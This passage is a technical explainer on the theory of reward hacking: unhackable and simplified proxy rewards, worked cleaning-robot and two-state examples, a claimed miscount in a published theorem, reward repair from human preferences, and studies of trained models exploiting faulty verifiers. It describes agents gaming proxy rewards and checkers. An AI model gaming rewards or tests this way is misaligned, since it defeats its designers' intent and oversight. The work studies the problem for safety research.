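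A pair that passes on deterministic policies can also fail when the same randomness is added to every policy. Suppose an agent explores while it learns. At each step, it picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise follows its deterministic policy. There are still only four policies to compare, but each is now noisy. With ε = 0.1, the noisy π00 has a true return of 1.39 and a proxy return of 1.29, while the noisy π01 has 2.20 and 1.20. The noisy π00 now has the higher proxy return because it spends more time in state 0, where an accidental action 1 earns 3 instead of 0. For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, the noisy π00's proxy return is higher by ε(1−ε) and its true return is lower by (1−ε)².

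Theorem 2 also applies to the four noisy policies, so some other proxy is unhackable with R₁ on them without being equivalent to it. But a proxy that passes the test on the deterministic policies may fail it on the noisy ones, so a designer has to decide which list to test.

The example is typical, because if two rewards pass the test without being equivalent, one of them ties two policies that have different returns under the other. Suppose the proxy ties policies u and v, and u has the lower true return. If some policy has a higher proxy return than u, shift u's visit counts slightly towards that policy's. This raises u's proxy return above v's, while its true return stays below v's. If no policy has a higher proxy return, shift v's visit counts slightly towards those of a policy with a lower one. Either way, the shifted policy and the unshifted one form an inversion, and the shift can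 be as small as we like. If the tie is in the true reward instead, the same argument works with the two rewards swapped.

### What the result is worth to a designer

Theorem 2 proves that a useful proxy exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the designer cannot write down. On a long list, many policies have nearly the same return, so the first new tie comes early. The proxy then differs only slightly from the true reward and saves the designer almost no work. Proxies that differ more can also pass the test. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out a whole room, though it only just passes.

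The equivalent proxies may be more useful to a designer. A proxy equivalent to R₁ over all stochastic policies must have slopes in exactly the ratio 1 to 5, but over the four deterministic policies it can have any direction between 72° and 90°. For instance, the reward (0, 3, 2, 2) has slopes 1 and 4 and puts the four policies in the same order as R₁.

A proxy can differ slightly from the true reward and still order the listed policies the same way. If each entry of a reward changes by at most η, each return changes by at most η/(1−γ), and the gap between two returns by at most 2η/(1−γ). So if the policies on the list all have different true returns, their order stays the same when 2η/(1−γ) is less than the smallest gap. For R₁ the smallest gap is 1 and γ is 0.5, so any proxy that differs from R₁ by less than 0.25 in every entry is equivalent to it on the list. Such a proxy has no ties that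 a small amount of exploration could break, so it also orders the four slightly noisy policies correctly.

The guaranteed error tolerance shrinks as the number of states grows, because the returns of |A|^|S| deterministic policies must fit in a fixed range. Ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, their returns lie between 0 and 10. If the returns all differ, the smallest gap is at most 10/1,048,575, and the bound above guarantees the ordering only for errors below about 0.0000005 per entry. Larger errors may be harmless, but the designer would have to check.

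The check also becomes impractical. Sorting the policies by the sum of their two returns avoids comparing all 550 billion pairs, but still requires computing both returns for a million policies. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, too many to list.

### Choosing between two policies

The test is more practical when the list is very short. A designer may only need to know whether a newly trained policy is better than the one already in use. People can often judge which of two behaviours they prefer even if they cannot write a reward function that captures the preference.

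The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relies on such judgements. In each round, people compare the newly trained policy with the fixed reference policy, and the method refits its correction of the proxy to all the comparisons so far. The guarantee described earlier is that the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable on these two policies once the trained policy stops changing.

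The proof measures behaviour by *regret*. An action's shortfall is how much worse it is than the best available action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The regret of a run is the discounted sum of its actions' shortfalls, so bad luck alone does not add to it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each round finds a policy that is exactly optimal for the corrected proxy.
- People always prefer the run with less regret under the true reward, without error, and the method fits the correction using the same model of preferences.
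- The comparisons cover every run that either policy can produce, in every possible pairing, and there are finitely many runs.
- The corrected proxy agrees with every recorded preference.
- The method always compares the trained policy with the reference policy, and the penalties that keep the correction small fade away over time.

The proof also assumes a single starting state, but it still applies when there are several, because we can add an artificial first state that leads to each of them with the right probability.

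Suppose the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds. People have then already compared all its runs with all the reference policy's runs. The trained policy is optimal under the corrected proxy, so its runs have zero regret under that proxy, and no run of the reference policy has less. Because the corrected proxy agrees with every recorded preference, no run of the trained policy has more true regret than any run of the reference policy. The trained policy's average true regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's. Average regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, so the trained policy's true return is at least as high.

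The trained policy is also optimal for the corrected proxy, so the two policies form no inversion.

Theorem 2 does not provide this guarantee, because it requires policies that are not all on a line. With two policies, passing the test means that both rewards rank the same policy higher or that at least one reward ranks them equally. This is useful for choosing between the two, but it does not ensure that the trained policy is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which the method ends with a policy that is better than the reference but not the best available. Every comparison already agrees with the corrected proxy, so the method makes no further corrections.

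Their experiments do not meet all the assumptions. Regret was too hard to calculate, so the researchers simulated the preferences from the true returns of whole runs, with random errors. They compared samples of 19 to 79 runs per policy in each round instead of every possible run, and the training algorithm did not necessarily find optimal policies. They argue that error-free preferences are plausible when one policy is hacking the proxy and the other is safe, since the difference should be obvious. They are less sure that people judge whole runs by regret, because the evidence comes from shorter segments.

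The method nevertheless produced policies with higher true returns than the reference policy in all four test environments: pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small gridworld. The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the corrected proxies, for longer than they had during the repair. True performance stayed the same or improved in traffic control and the pandemic environment. It eventually deteriorated in the insulin environment, which can happen when training reaches policies that nobody has compared.

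## Finding a simpler reward that reverses no ranking

A designer who cannot write down the whole true reward might settle for a coarser proxy, one that drops some of the true reward's distinctions and never contradicts the rest. An unhackable proxy need not be coarser in this sense, because it may also add distinctions. For example, the cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] ranks the attic above the kitchen, although an owner with the true reward [1, 1, 1] values them equally. The extra distinction does no harm, but it means the proxy is not a simpler version of the true reward.

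Skalse and colleagues therefore define a narrower relation. A reward R₂ is a *simplification* of R₁ on a policy set if it meets three conditions:

- if J₁(π) < J₁(π′), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), so no ranking reverses
- if J₁(π) = J₁(π′), then J₂(π) = J₂(π′), so no tie breaks
- some two policies have different returns under R₁ and equal returns under R₂, so at least one new tie appears.

A constant reward simplifies every non-trivial reward in this sense, so the paper calls a simplification trivial if R₂ gives every policy the same return. Unlike unhackability, simplification has a direction, and when R₂ is a simplification of R₁, R₁ is a *refinement* of R₂.

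Suppose training moves from one policy to another. What the proxy return implies about the true return depends on how the two rewards are related:

| The proxy is | If the proxy return rises, the true return | If the proxy return stays the same, the true return |
|---|---|---|
| unhackable with the true reward | rises or stays the same | may rise or fall |
| a simplification of the true reward | rises | may rise or fall |
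| a refinement of the true reward | rises or stays the same | stays the same |
| equivalent to the true reward | rises | stays the same |

A simplification therefore guarantees slightly more than unhackability does. If the true return stays the same, so does the proxy return, and if the true return falls, the proxy return cannot rise. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later Alignment Forum summary of the paper, says the attraction is that every improvement under the proxy is a real improvement, even though the proxy misses some of what people care about.

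A refinement would be even safer, since an agent could not move to a worse policy while its proxy return stayed the same. But a refinement has to include every distinction the true reward makes, and the designer could not write them all down.

In one of the earlier cleaning robot examples, the proxy [1, 1, 1] simplifies the true reward [1, 1.5, 2]. The eight true returns all differ, so the proxy has no ties to break, and counting rooms never reverses their order.

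Skalse and colleagues compare simplification to quantilization, which picks a policy at random from the best few percent. Quantilization treats those policies as interchangeable, which resembles giving them equal returns. Simplification can also merge policies in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, and it doesn't require the designer to be able to sample from the best ones. But it can only merge groups of policies that some reward function can tie, whereas a quantilizer can use any cut-off. In the two-state environment, no non-trivial reward ties exactly three of the four deterministic policies, so no simplification can merge just the best three.

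### Combining simplifications

Two proxies that simplify the same true reward in different ways cannot rank any two policies in opposite orders. If one proxy's return rises from one policy to another, the true return must also rise, so the other proxy's return cannot fall. In the two-state environment, (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2, 2) both simplify (0, 4, 2, 2). One ties the two worst policies, and the other ties the two best.

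Every unhackable pair has this form, if we also allow a reward to be equivalent to the one it came from. We can show this by adding the two rewards, R₁ and R₂. If two policies have the same total return J₁ + J₂, any difference in J₁ would need an opposite difference in J₂. That would be an inversion, so the policies tie under both rewards. If one policy has a higher total, neither its J₁ nor its J₂ can be lower, because the other would then have to be higher, which is also an inversion. So any two policies that differ under either reward also differ under the sum, in the same order. For instance, neither [1, 1, 0] nor [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of the other, but both are simplifications of their sum, [2, 2, 1].

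Simplifications of two different rewards have no such guarantee. The proxy [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2], and the proxy [1, 0, 0] simplifies [4, 2, 1], where the attic is worth more than the other two rooms together. These two proxies are a hackable pair because they disagree about whether cleaning the attic is better than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Two refinements of the same reward may conflict as well. The constant reward is the easiest example, because every non-trivial reward refines it. A less extreme example is (0, 3, 2, 1), which gives π00 and π01 the same return. Both (0, 4, 2, 2) and (0, 2.5, 2, 0.5) refine it, but they break the tie in opposite directions. The first gives π00 and π01 returns of 1 and 2, while the second gives them returns of 1 and 0.5. A shared simplification is therefore no reason to treat one reward as a safe substitute for another.

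Unlike unhackable steps in general, simplifications can be chained. If R₂ simplifies R₁ and R₃ simplifies R₂, then R₃ simplifies R₁, because each step preserves ties and reverses no ranking. The earlier chain from [1, 1, 1] to [1, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] ended in a hackable pair because each step broke a tie, the first between the attic and the kitchen and the second between the attic and the bedroom.

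### When a simplification exists

On a finite list of policies, Theorem 3 in Skalse and colleagues' paper gives a procedure for deciding whether a true reward has a non-trivial simplification:

1. Group the policies by true return, so that policies in the same group tie.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every other policy in the group.
3. Pool the differences from all the groups and count how many independent directions they contain. Call this number k.
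4. Find the dimension d of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane and so on) that contains the visit counts of all the policies on the list.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ d − 2. The published theorem counts the dimension in the last step differently, and the difference matters, but the reasoning behind the theorem supports the condition given here.

On a flat space of d dimensions, d slopes determine how a reward orders the policies. In the two-state environment, these were the slopes per unit of x and y. A simplification must preserve the true reward's ties, so its return must not change along any of the k tied directions. Each independent tied direction adds one equation that the slopes must satisfy, which leaves one fewer slope free.

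If d − k is 1, the only slopes that satisfy the equations are multiples of the true reward's. A positive multiple gives an equivalent reward, zero gives a trivial one, and a negative multiple reverses every ranking, so no useful simplification exists. If d − k is at least 2, the designer can gradually turn the true reward towards its negative without breaking a tie or passing through a trivial reward. As in the proof of Theorem 2, the first new tie appears before any ranking reverses, and the reward at that point is a simplification.

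Each of the cleaning robot's policies can be written as three numbers, with 1 for a room it cleans and 0 for a room it leaves. The return is linear in these numbers, so they can stand in for visit counts, and d is 3. If the true reward is [1, 2, 3], the only two policies that tie are cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning both the attic and the bedroom. Their difference is (1, 1, −1), so k is 1. Since 1 ≤ 3 − 2, a non-trivial simplification exists.

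To find the simpler reward, we keep the tie by making the kitchen worth as much as the attic and the bedroom together, so the proxy has the form [a, b, a + b]. Starting from a = 1 and b = 2, we can lower b until the bedroom is worth the same as the attic, or lower a until the attic is worth nothing.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 2, 3] | Proxy [1, 1, 2] | Proxy [0, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
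| attic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| attic, bedroom | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| kitchen | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| attic, kitchen | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| all three | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Neither proxy column falls anywhere, and both keep the tie at 3. Apart from rewards equivalent to these two, the true reward has no other non-trivial simplification, because a negative a or an a above b would reverse a ranking. Setting only the attic's value to 0 gives [0, 2, 3], which is unhackable with the true reward but is not a simplification, because it breaks the tie by ranking the kitchen above the attic and bedroom together. To drop the attic and keep the tie, the designer must also lower the kitchen's value to match the bedroom's.

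*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* argues that such results are unlikely to help much in practice, because on a finite list the second reward can differ only slightly from the first. On the robot's short list the change is substantial, since [0, 2, 2] reduces seven different true returns to three. But finding that proxy required knowing the complete true reward, as with Theorem 2.

### How ties use up the room

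With the true reward [1, 1, 1], the three policies that clean one room tie, and so do the three that clean two. The one-room group gives the differences (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The two-room group adds nothing new, because swapping one room for another changes a policy in the same way whether or not the robot also cleans a third room. So k is 2, which exceeds d − 2 = 1, and [1, 1, 1] has no non-trivial simplification. We can confirm this directly, since a proxy that keeps the one-room ties has to value all rooms equally. But [1, 1, 0] is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to [1, 1, 1], so requiring a non-trivial simplification is strictly more demanding than requiring such a proxy.

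The number of independent directions in the ties therefore matters, not the number of tied policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that an agent can walk around on either side for the same reward. Every policy that has to pass the obstacle comes in two versions, left and right. If switching sides changes the visit counts in the same way for every such policy, all these ties together add only one direction. Two policies that differ only in states they never reach have identical visit counts, so their tie adds no direction.

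The value of k is largest when large groups of policies tie in many different ways, or when many small groups each tie in a different way. When the policy set includes all stochastic policies, the policies tied with a given one form an entire contour of the return. k then equals d − 1 for every non-trivial reward, so none has a non-trivial simplification, which agrees with Theorem 1.

The same argument rules out nontrivial simplifications on some infinite sets without volume. In their workshop paper, Skalse and colleagues consider the outline of a triangle whose corners are policies A, B and C and whose sides are the mixtures of each pair. With the earlier lever returns of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, B ties with the equal mixture of A and C. This gives k = 1 and d = 2, and the only simplification is the trivial one.

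The other half of the criterion needs a finite list, as Theorem 2 does. Take B together with all the mixtures of A and C except the equal one. No two of these policies tie, so k is 0 and the count would allow a simplification. But some mixtures have true returns arbitrarily close to B's return of 1, both above and below it. Any change in the direction of the reward therefore reverses B's ranking against some of them.

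### The published count is one too high

Theorem 3, as printed, defines the dimension of a set as the number of linearly independent vectors in it. This correctly gives k for the pooled differences. It gives d + 1 for the visit counts because, as in the proof of Theorem 1, the flat space that contains them does not pass through the origin. Skalse and Abate use this fact in their own dimension count. The printed condition therefore amounts to k ≤ d − 1 instead of k ≤ d − 2.

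Two hand calculations show that the difference matters. They are easy to repeat, but they are not a published correction.

Suppose the list has two policies with different true returns. Their visit counts are linearly independent vectors and there are no ties, so the printed condition becomes 0 ≤ 2 − 2. This holds, which would mean a non-trivial simplification exists. But none does, because the only possible new tie is between the two policies, and a reward that ties them is trivial. With d, which is 1 because two points lie on a line, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 1 − 2 and correctly fails.

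Take the four deterministic policies of the two-state environment and the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1), which orders them π00 = π01 < π11 < π10. The one tie gives k = 1. Three of the four visit-count vectors are linearly independent, so the printed condition becomes 1 ≤ 3 − 2, which holds and again predicts a simplification. But a reward that keeps π00 and π01 tied must have zero slope in x. Its return then depends only on y, which is 0 for the tied policies, 0.5 for π11 and 1 for π10. A positive slope in y reproduces the ordering, a negative slope reverses it, and a zero slope ties everything, so no simplification exists. The policies lie in a plane, so d is 2, and the condition 1 ≤ 2 − 2 correctly fails.

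Every non-trivial reward satisfies the printed condition. The tied directions cannot include a direction along which the return changes, so k is at most d − 1 whenever the reward is non-trivial. Read literally, Theorem 3 would mean that every non-trivial reward has a non-trivial simplification on every finite list. Skalse and colleagues contradict this a few paragraphs later, using the two-state environment as an example. Their criterion matches that environment if d is counted as a flat dimension: the 12 strict orderings have non-trivial simplifications, and the 12 with one tie do not.

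The error is in the count and doesn't affect the idea of the proof. The proof assumes that a reward is trivial only if the vector representing it is zero. This is true for a vector of d slopes but false with one more dimension, because a constant reward then has a non-zero vector but still ties every policy. The trivial rewards fill a line through the origin, and in a plane of tie-preserving rewards that line separates the true reward from its negative. The proof subtracts one for each group of tied policies, as it must, but omits the same subtraction for the whole list.

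Corollary 3 has the same problem. It states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite list of at least two policies whose returns all differ. This is false for a list of two policies, and for any longer list whose visit counts lie on one line, the same case that the published Theorem 2 does not account for. The corollary becomes correct if we require that the visit counts do not all lie on one line, which makes d at least 2 while k is 0.

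*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects Theorem 2 with this condition but does not discuss Theorem 3 or Corollary 3. The workshop and conference versions of the original paper give the same count, and the later Alignment Forum summary mentions neither result.

### The cleaning robot as a cube

Skalse and colleagues picture the robot's eight policies as the corners of a cube, with one edge direction for each room. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. Cleaning all three rooms must then have the same return as cleaning only those two. The returns differ by the value of the attic, so that value must be zero.

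If cleaning the attic adds no reward in one case, it adds none in any case, whether the robot also cleans the bedroom, the kitchen, both, or neither. Four parallel edges of the cube connect the pairs of policies that differ only in the attic. Because the two policies in each pair tie, each edge shrinks to a point, and the cube becomes a square with corners for neither room, the bedroom, the kitchen, and both.

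Other ties flatten the cube along other directions. Giving the attic and the bedroom equal values flattens it along the diagonal of a face, so two pairs of corners meet and six distinct points remain. Making the kitchen worth as much as the attic and the bedroom together flattens it along a long diagonal, so only one pair of corners meets and the reward [1, 2, 3] has a single tie.

The picture also explains the 2 in Theorem 3. The ties of the true reward already reduce the list from d dimensions to d − k. A simplification must remove at least one more dimension and leave at least one along which to rank the policies, so d − k must be at least 2.

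However, a reward with this shape can still reverse a ranking. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, setting the attic to zero gives [0, 1.5, 2]. This ranks cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, although the true returns are 2 and 2.5. If the attic were worth only 0.4, the same change would be a simplification, because cleaning the attic would never make up the 0.5 difference between the bedroom and the kitchen.

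The owner's conditional wish fails because the reward for cleaning several rooms is the sum of the rooms' values. If the robot instead makes a single choice among eight options, and the designer can set each option's reward separately, the environment is an eight-armed bandit. The designer can then give cleaning everything the same reward as cleaning only the bedroom and the kitchen, without changing the rewards of the other options.

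In the bandit, d is 7. Even the reward of the owner who values all rooms equally can now be simplified, because the two groups of three tied policies make k = 4, which is below 7 − 2 = 5. One simplification gives 0 for no rooms, 1 for one room and 2 for two or more.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that a less diverse set of policies creates more potential for simplification, if we measure diversity by the dimension d of the visit counts. For a fixed k, their inequality implies the reverse, because a larger d leaves more room for simplification. Adding a policy reduces that room only if it creates a tie in a new direction without increasing d.

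### A step function in place of a bell curve

Changes that look like simplifications often don't meet the definition. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter can push the true reward arbitrarily low. Their result applies to settings where each extra unit of a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the others. Rounding a reward can also fail to meet the definition.

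The earlier hallway example, with a bell curve as the true reward and a step function as the proxy, shows how. To put numbers on it, let the true reward x steps from the centre of the hallway be e^(−x²/8), and let the proxy be 1 up to three steps away and 0 beyond that:

| Steps from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

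For individual positions, the step function behaves like a simplification, because it merges the positions near the middle and never ranks a worse position above a better one. But the agent's return is an average over positions, and the step function does not preserve averages.

Suppose the agent starts three steps from the centre. If it stays there, it earns 0.32 per step under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. If it moves one step in a random direction and then stays, it is equally likely to end up two or four steps from the centre. Its expected reward per step is then 0.37 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. Staying at the start therefore has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than making the random move.

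Under the bell curve, a step inwards gains 0.28 and a step outwards loses 0.19, so the gamble is worth taking. Under the step function, a step inwards gains nothing and a step outwards loses 1, so the gamble isn't worth taking. The step function keeps the order of the positions but changes the sizes of the gaps between them, and whether a gamble is worth taking depends on those sizes.

Forbidding random actions does not necessarily stop the proxy from reversing a ranking, because the environment can still be random. Suppose the agent starts three or four steps from the centre, on the same side, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. One deterministic policy moves from four steps away to three, where the proxy's reward begins, and stays there. Another stays put if it starts four steps away but walks to the centre if it starts three steps away. The first policy has a higher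 proxy return than the second (9.5 against 5) but a lower true return (3.15 against 5.11).

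## Is the definition too strict to guide practice?

When policies can be random, a slightly inaccurate proxy fails the test just as a useless one does. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* calls it "clearly too restrictive", and even *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which builds on the definition, accepts that small, rare inversions are unlikely to threaten safety. Critics mean several things by "too strict", and some of their complaints matter more than others.

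### Hackable pairs that training never hacks

A single inversion anywhere in the policy set makes a pair of reward functions hackable, even if training would never move from one of the inversion's two policies to the other. The two-state environment is an extreme case. With the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), there is an inversion near every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Yet the true return never falls if an engineer trains on this proxy by gradient ascent with small steps, repeatedly adjusting p and q (the probabilities of action 1 in states 0 and 1) in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

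A small step along the proxy's gradient raises the true return whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive. At p = q = 0.5 the gradients are (3, −1) and (3.25, 0.25), so the dot product is 9.75 − 0.25 = 9.5. The gradients for general p and q have a positive dot product at every policy in the square. Training therefore raises both returns until it reaches π10, which is the best policy under both rewards.

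Another training method can hack the same pair. Neural networks usually adjust scores that a formula called softmax converts into probabilities, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 then change slowly. Suppose training starts at p = 0.001 and q = 0.5. Raising p would improve both returns, but at first p hardly moves, and q falls about 20 times as fast as p rises because leaving state 1 has a very slightly higher proxy return than staying. The true return drops by about 0.01 before p has risen enough for both returns to climb.

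*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports larger differences between runs. The researchers simulated training on an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. They varied how common hacks were at the start of training. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted responses, acceptance and correctness both rose. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning.

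The probability of a correct response is the acceptance rate times the share of accepted responses that are not hacks. If acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the share of hacks rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of a correct response falls from 0.35 to 0.30. The paper proves that, when training follows the gradient exactly, a run contains an inversion if and only if, at some moment, the growing share of hacks lowers this probability faster than rising acceptance raises it.

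The best defence of the definition is that it was meant as a worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever path training takes. But by Theorem 1, almost no proxy can meet this standard on a policy set with volume, and a test that nearly every candidate fails does not help designers choose between candidates. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five. All nine proxies would almost certainly have failed the strict test. A designer should therefore treat a failed test as the lack of a guarantee, not as a prediction of hacking.

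### Good behaviour that the proxy misses

Skalse and colleagues trace the main problem to the symmetry of their definition. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could, in principle, solve climate change instead. Solving climate change has a very high true return and a low proxy return, so it forms an inversion with ordinary dishwashing. But nobody needs to worry about this inversion, because the agent is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change by accident.

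Formally, every inversion is also a harmful step. An agent that had solved climate change could raise its proxy return by going back to the sink, but its true return would fall. However, the agent can take this step during training only if it has already learned the better policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that future work weigh inversions by how likely they are to come up in training.

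They make an exception for *simple* behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, because training may find these early. If it does, the designer sees good results, trusts the proxy and keeps training while the true return declines. The true return followed this pattern in the earlier language-model example, rising at first and then falling as the KL penalty weakened.

We can remove the symmetry by fixing a starting policy and asking only whether some other policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Solving climate change then no longer counts against the proxy unless training starts from a policy that solves it. But exactly the same pairs still fail if the starting policy takes every action with positive probability and the policy set contains all stationary policies. Under those conditions, if the rewards are neither trivial nor equivalent, either their contours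 cross at the starting policy or the two returns rise in opposite directions there. In both cases, some nearby policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

The symmetry is therefore an awkward feature of the definition, but removing it would make hardly any more proxies unhackable. Even without the far-fetched inversions, ordinary ways of washing dishes would still produce others, for example by working a little faster and breaking a few more plates.

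### Near misses and absurd proxies

According to *Correlated Proxies*, a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that nobody would choose, and it should specify how low the true return must fall before the result counts as hacking.

The paper uses the true reward multiplied by −1 to illustrate why absurd proxies should be excluded. Training on this negated reward lowers the true return, but it is a poor example of hacking because the negated reward was never a plausible stand-in for the true one. The definition of Skalse and colleagues classes it as hackable, along with proxies that almost match the true reward.

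Suppose that the cleaning robot may choose rooms at random and that the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0.99] is hackable because switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.995, raises the proxy return from 0.99 to 0.995 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.995. No switch that raises this proxy's return can lower the true return by more than 0.01. The proxy [−1, −1, −1] is also hackable, but training on it can take the robot from cleaning the whole house to cleaning nothing, lowering the true return by 3. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable, even though it is useless for training.

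The need for a threshold is clearest for language models trained on a reward learned from human feedback. People generally agree that a model has hacked its reward if long training makes it produce nonsense, but many would say only that the reward was imperfect if the answers are mediocre. The strict definition counts any loss of true return as hacking.

The criticism in *Correlated Proxies* succeeds when the definition is used to compare proxies. A defender could reply that the definition describes a guarantee and was never meant to separate good proxies from bad ones. That reply is only partly convincing, because Skalse and colleagues also offer unhackability as a notion of being "aligned enough", and such a notion should include [1, 1, 0.99] before it includes a constant.

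That paper meets both of its requirements by comparing policies with a trusted base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt its definition to restate the guarantee for their reward-repair method. They say the repaired proxy is not hackable under that definition because the trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy.

### Help, harm and ruin

Training on a hackable proxy could produce a helpful agent, a harmful one or a disaster. Marklund and colleagues argue that researchers need a scale to distinguish these outcomes, and they build that scale from two reference points.

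The *baseline value* is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but not necessarily catastrophic. For example, it may only have knocked over a vase. The *orthogonal value* is the expected true return from a course of events that has the simplest possible description and is unrelated to what people want. The paper's example is a city that a player has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft. Events unrelated to the player's wishes would leave only random blocks or air. That would be catastrophic for the player, but a malicious agent might do worse by filling the world with whatever the player most detests.

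The degree of catastrophe, η, measures how far performance V has fallen from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. Performance is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In the paper's gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Performance of 7.4 is harmful, but η is only about 0.05. At 3.9, half the baseline value is lost and η is 0.5.

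Marklund and colleagues also criticize the base policy in *Correlated Proxies*. The researcher can choose an excellent base policy, and an agent that falls short of it may still be much better than no agent. A single reference point also provides no scale, so falling slightly short and falling far short both count as hacking.

Their objection to the strict test is correct, but their scale does not replace the test. A designer applies the test to two reward functions before any policy exists, whereas the scale measures an agent's expected performance. The scale also requires a probability distribution over what the designer might want and a model of how the world would develop without the agent. Both are easy to write down for a gridworld but very hard for a real deployment. The scale does not help predict which proxies lead to catastrophe, either.

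An argument from hackability to catastrophe therefore needs another premise, and one candidate is power-seeking. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. Bostrom and others have argued that such power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic, but Skalse and colleagues note that nobody had rigorously established this claim.

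### Infinite environments and rewards that depend on history

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Real environments often violate these assumptions, but many can be restated to fit them.

Suppose an owner rewards the cleaning robot only the first time it cleans each of the three rooms. If the state records only the robot's location, the reward depends on history. Adding which rooms are already clean to the state makes the reward depend only on the present state and action, and increases the number of states from 3 to 3 · 2³ = 24.

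The same approach applies to text that a language model writes. The state is the text so far, so a reward for the whole response depends only on the final state and action. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, the number of states is huge but finite, at about 10^4,699.

Some true rewards depend on things the agent cannot observe, such as whether a user acts on a wrong answer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that any partially observed environment can be rewritten as a continuous one whose states are the agent's beliefs. Skalse and colleagues and that paper both leave such environments to future work.

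A simple extension of the short proof covers agents with memory, though. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its proxy return on the vertical axis. An agent with memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies, which puts its point on the line between theirs. Three policies whose points are not on one line therefore give a filled triangle of policies. Any filled triangle contains a point that is further right and lower than another, and the two policies at those points form an inversion.

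An unhackable pair must therefore have all its points on a single line that does not slope downwards. If the line is horizontal or vertical, one of the rewards is trivial, and if it slopes upwards, the rewards are equivalent. The argument requires finite expected returns, but does not depend on the number of states, what the agent can observe, or whether rewards depend on history. Using an infinite environment therefore does not, in general, avoid the impossibility result.

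Large trained models raise a different problem, which none of these results settles. A network with a trillion parameters has far too few to set its action probabilities independently in 10^4,699 states. The policies it can represent form a surface with no volume inside the set of all policies, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them directly. The network may also be unable to carry out the coin-toss mixtures exactly. Useful unhackable proxies might therefore exist for a particular network, but there is no known way to find or recognise one. It is also unknown how often training on a typical proxy will encounter an inversion, or how much true return it will lose.

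### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues infer from their theorem that a reward function must either encode broad human values, which may be intractable, or risk being hacked. Some researchers treat a reward function as a description of a task, while others treat it as an encoding of those broad values. A designer might hope to reward an agent for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without encouraging anything people would object to. But if we regard the narrow reward as a proxy for one that covers everything people care about, the theorem seems to imply that the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this argument, given the limitations of their definition.

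The theorem establishes only part of this argument. It applies only if a reward function can represent people's broad values, which some scholars dispute. Abel and colleagues (2021) showed that rewards of the kind used here cannot express every ordering of policies. In the two-state environment, for instance, no reward ranks both π00 and π11 above the other two deterministic policies. Someone who wants the agent to settle in one state, and does not mind which, may therefore have preferences that no reward function captures and to which Theorem 1 does not apply.

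The environment must also give the agent room to do something objectionable. Suppose a dishwashing robot chooses one of these actions each minute:

| Action | Narrow reward: plates washed | Broad reward: value to the household |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| wash slowly | 1 | 1 |
| wash fast | 1.2 | 0.9 |

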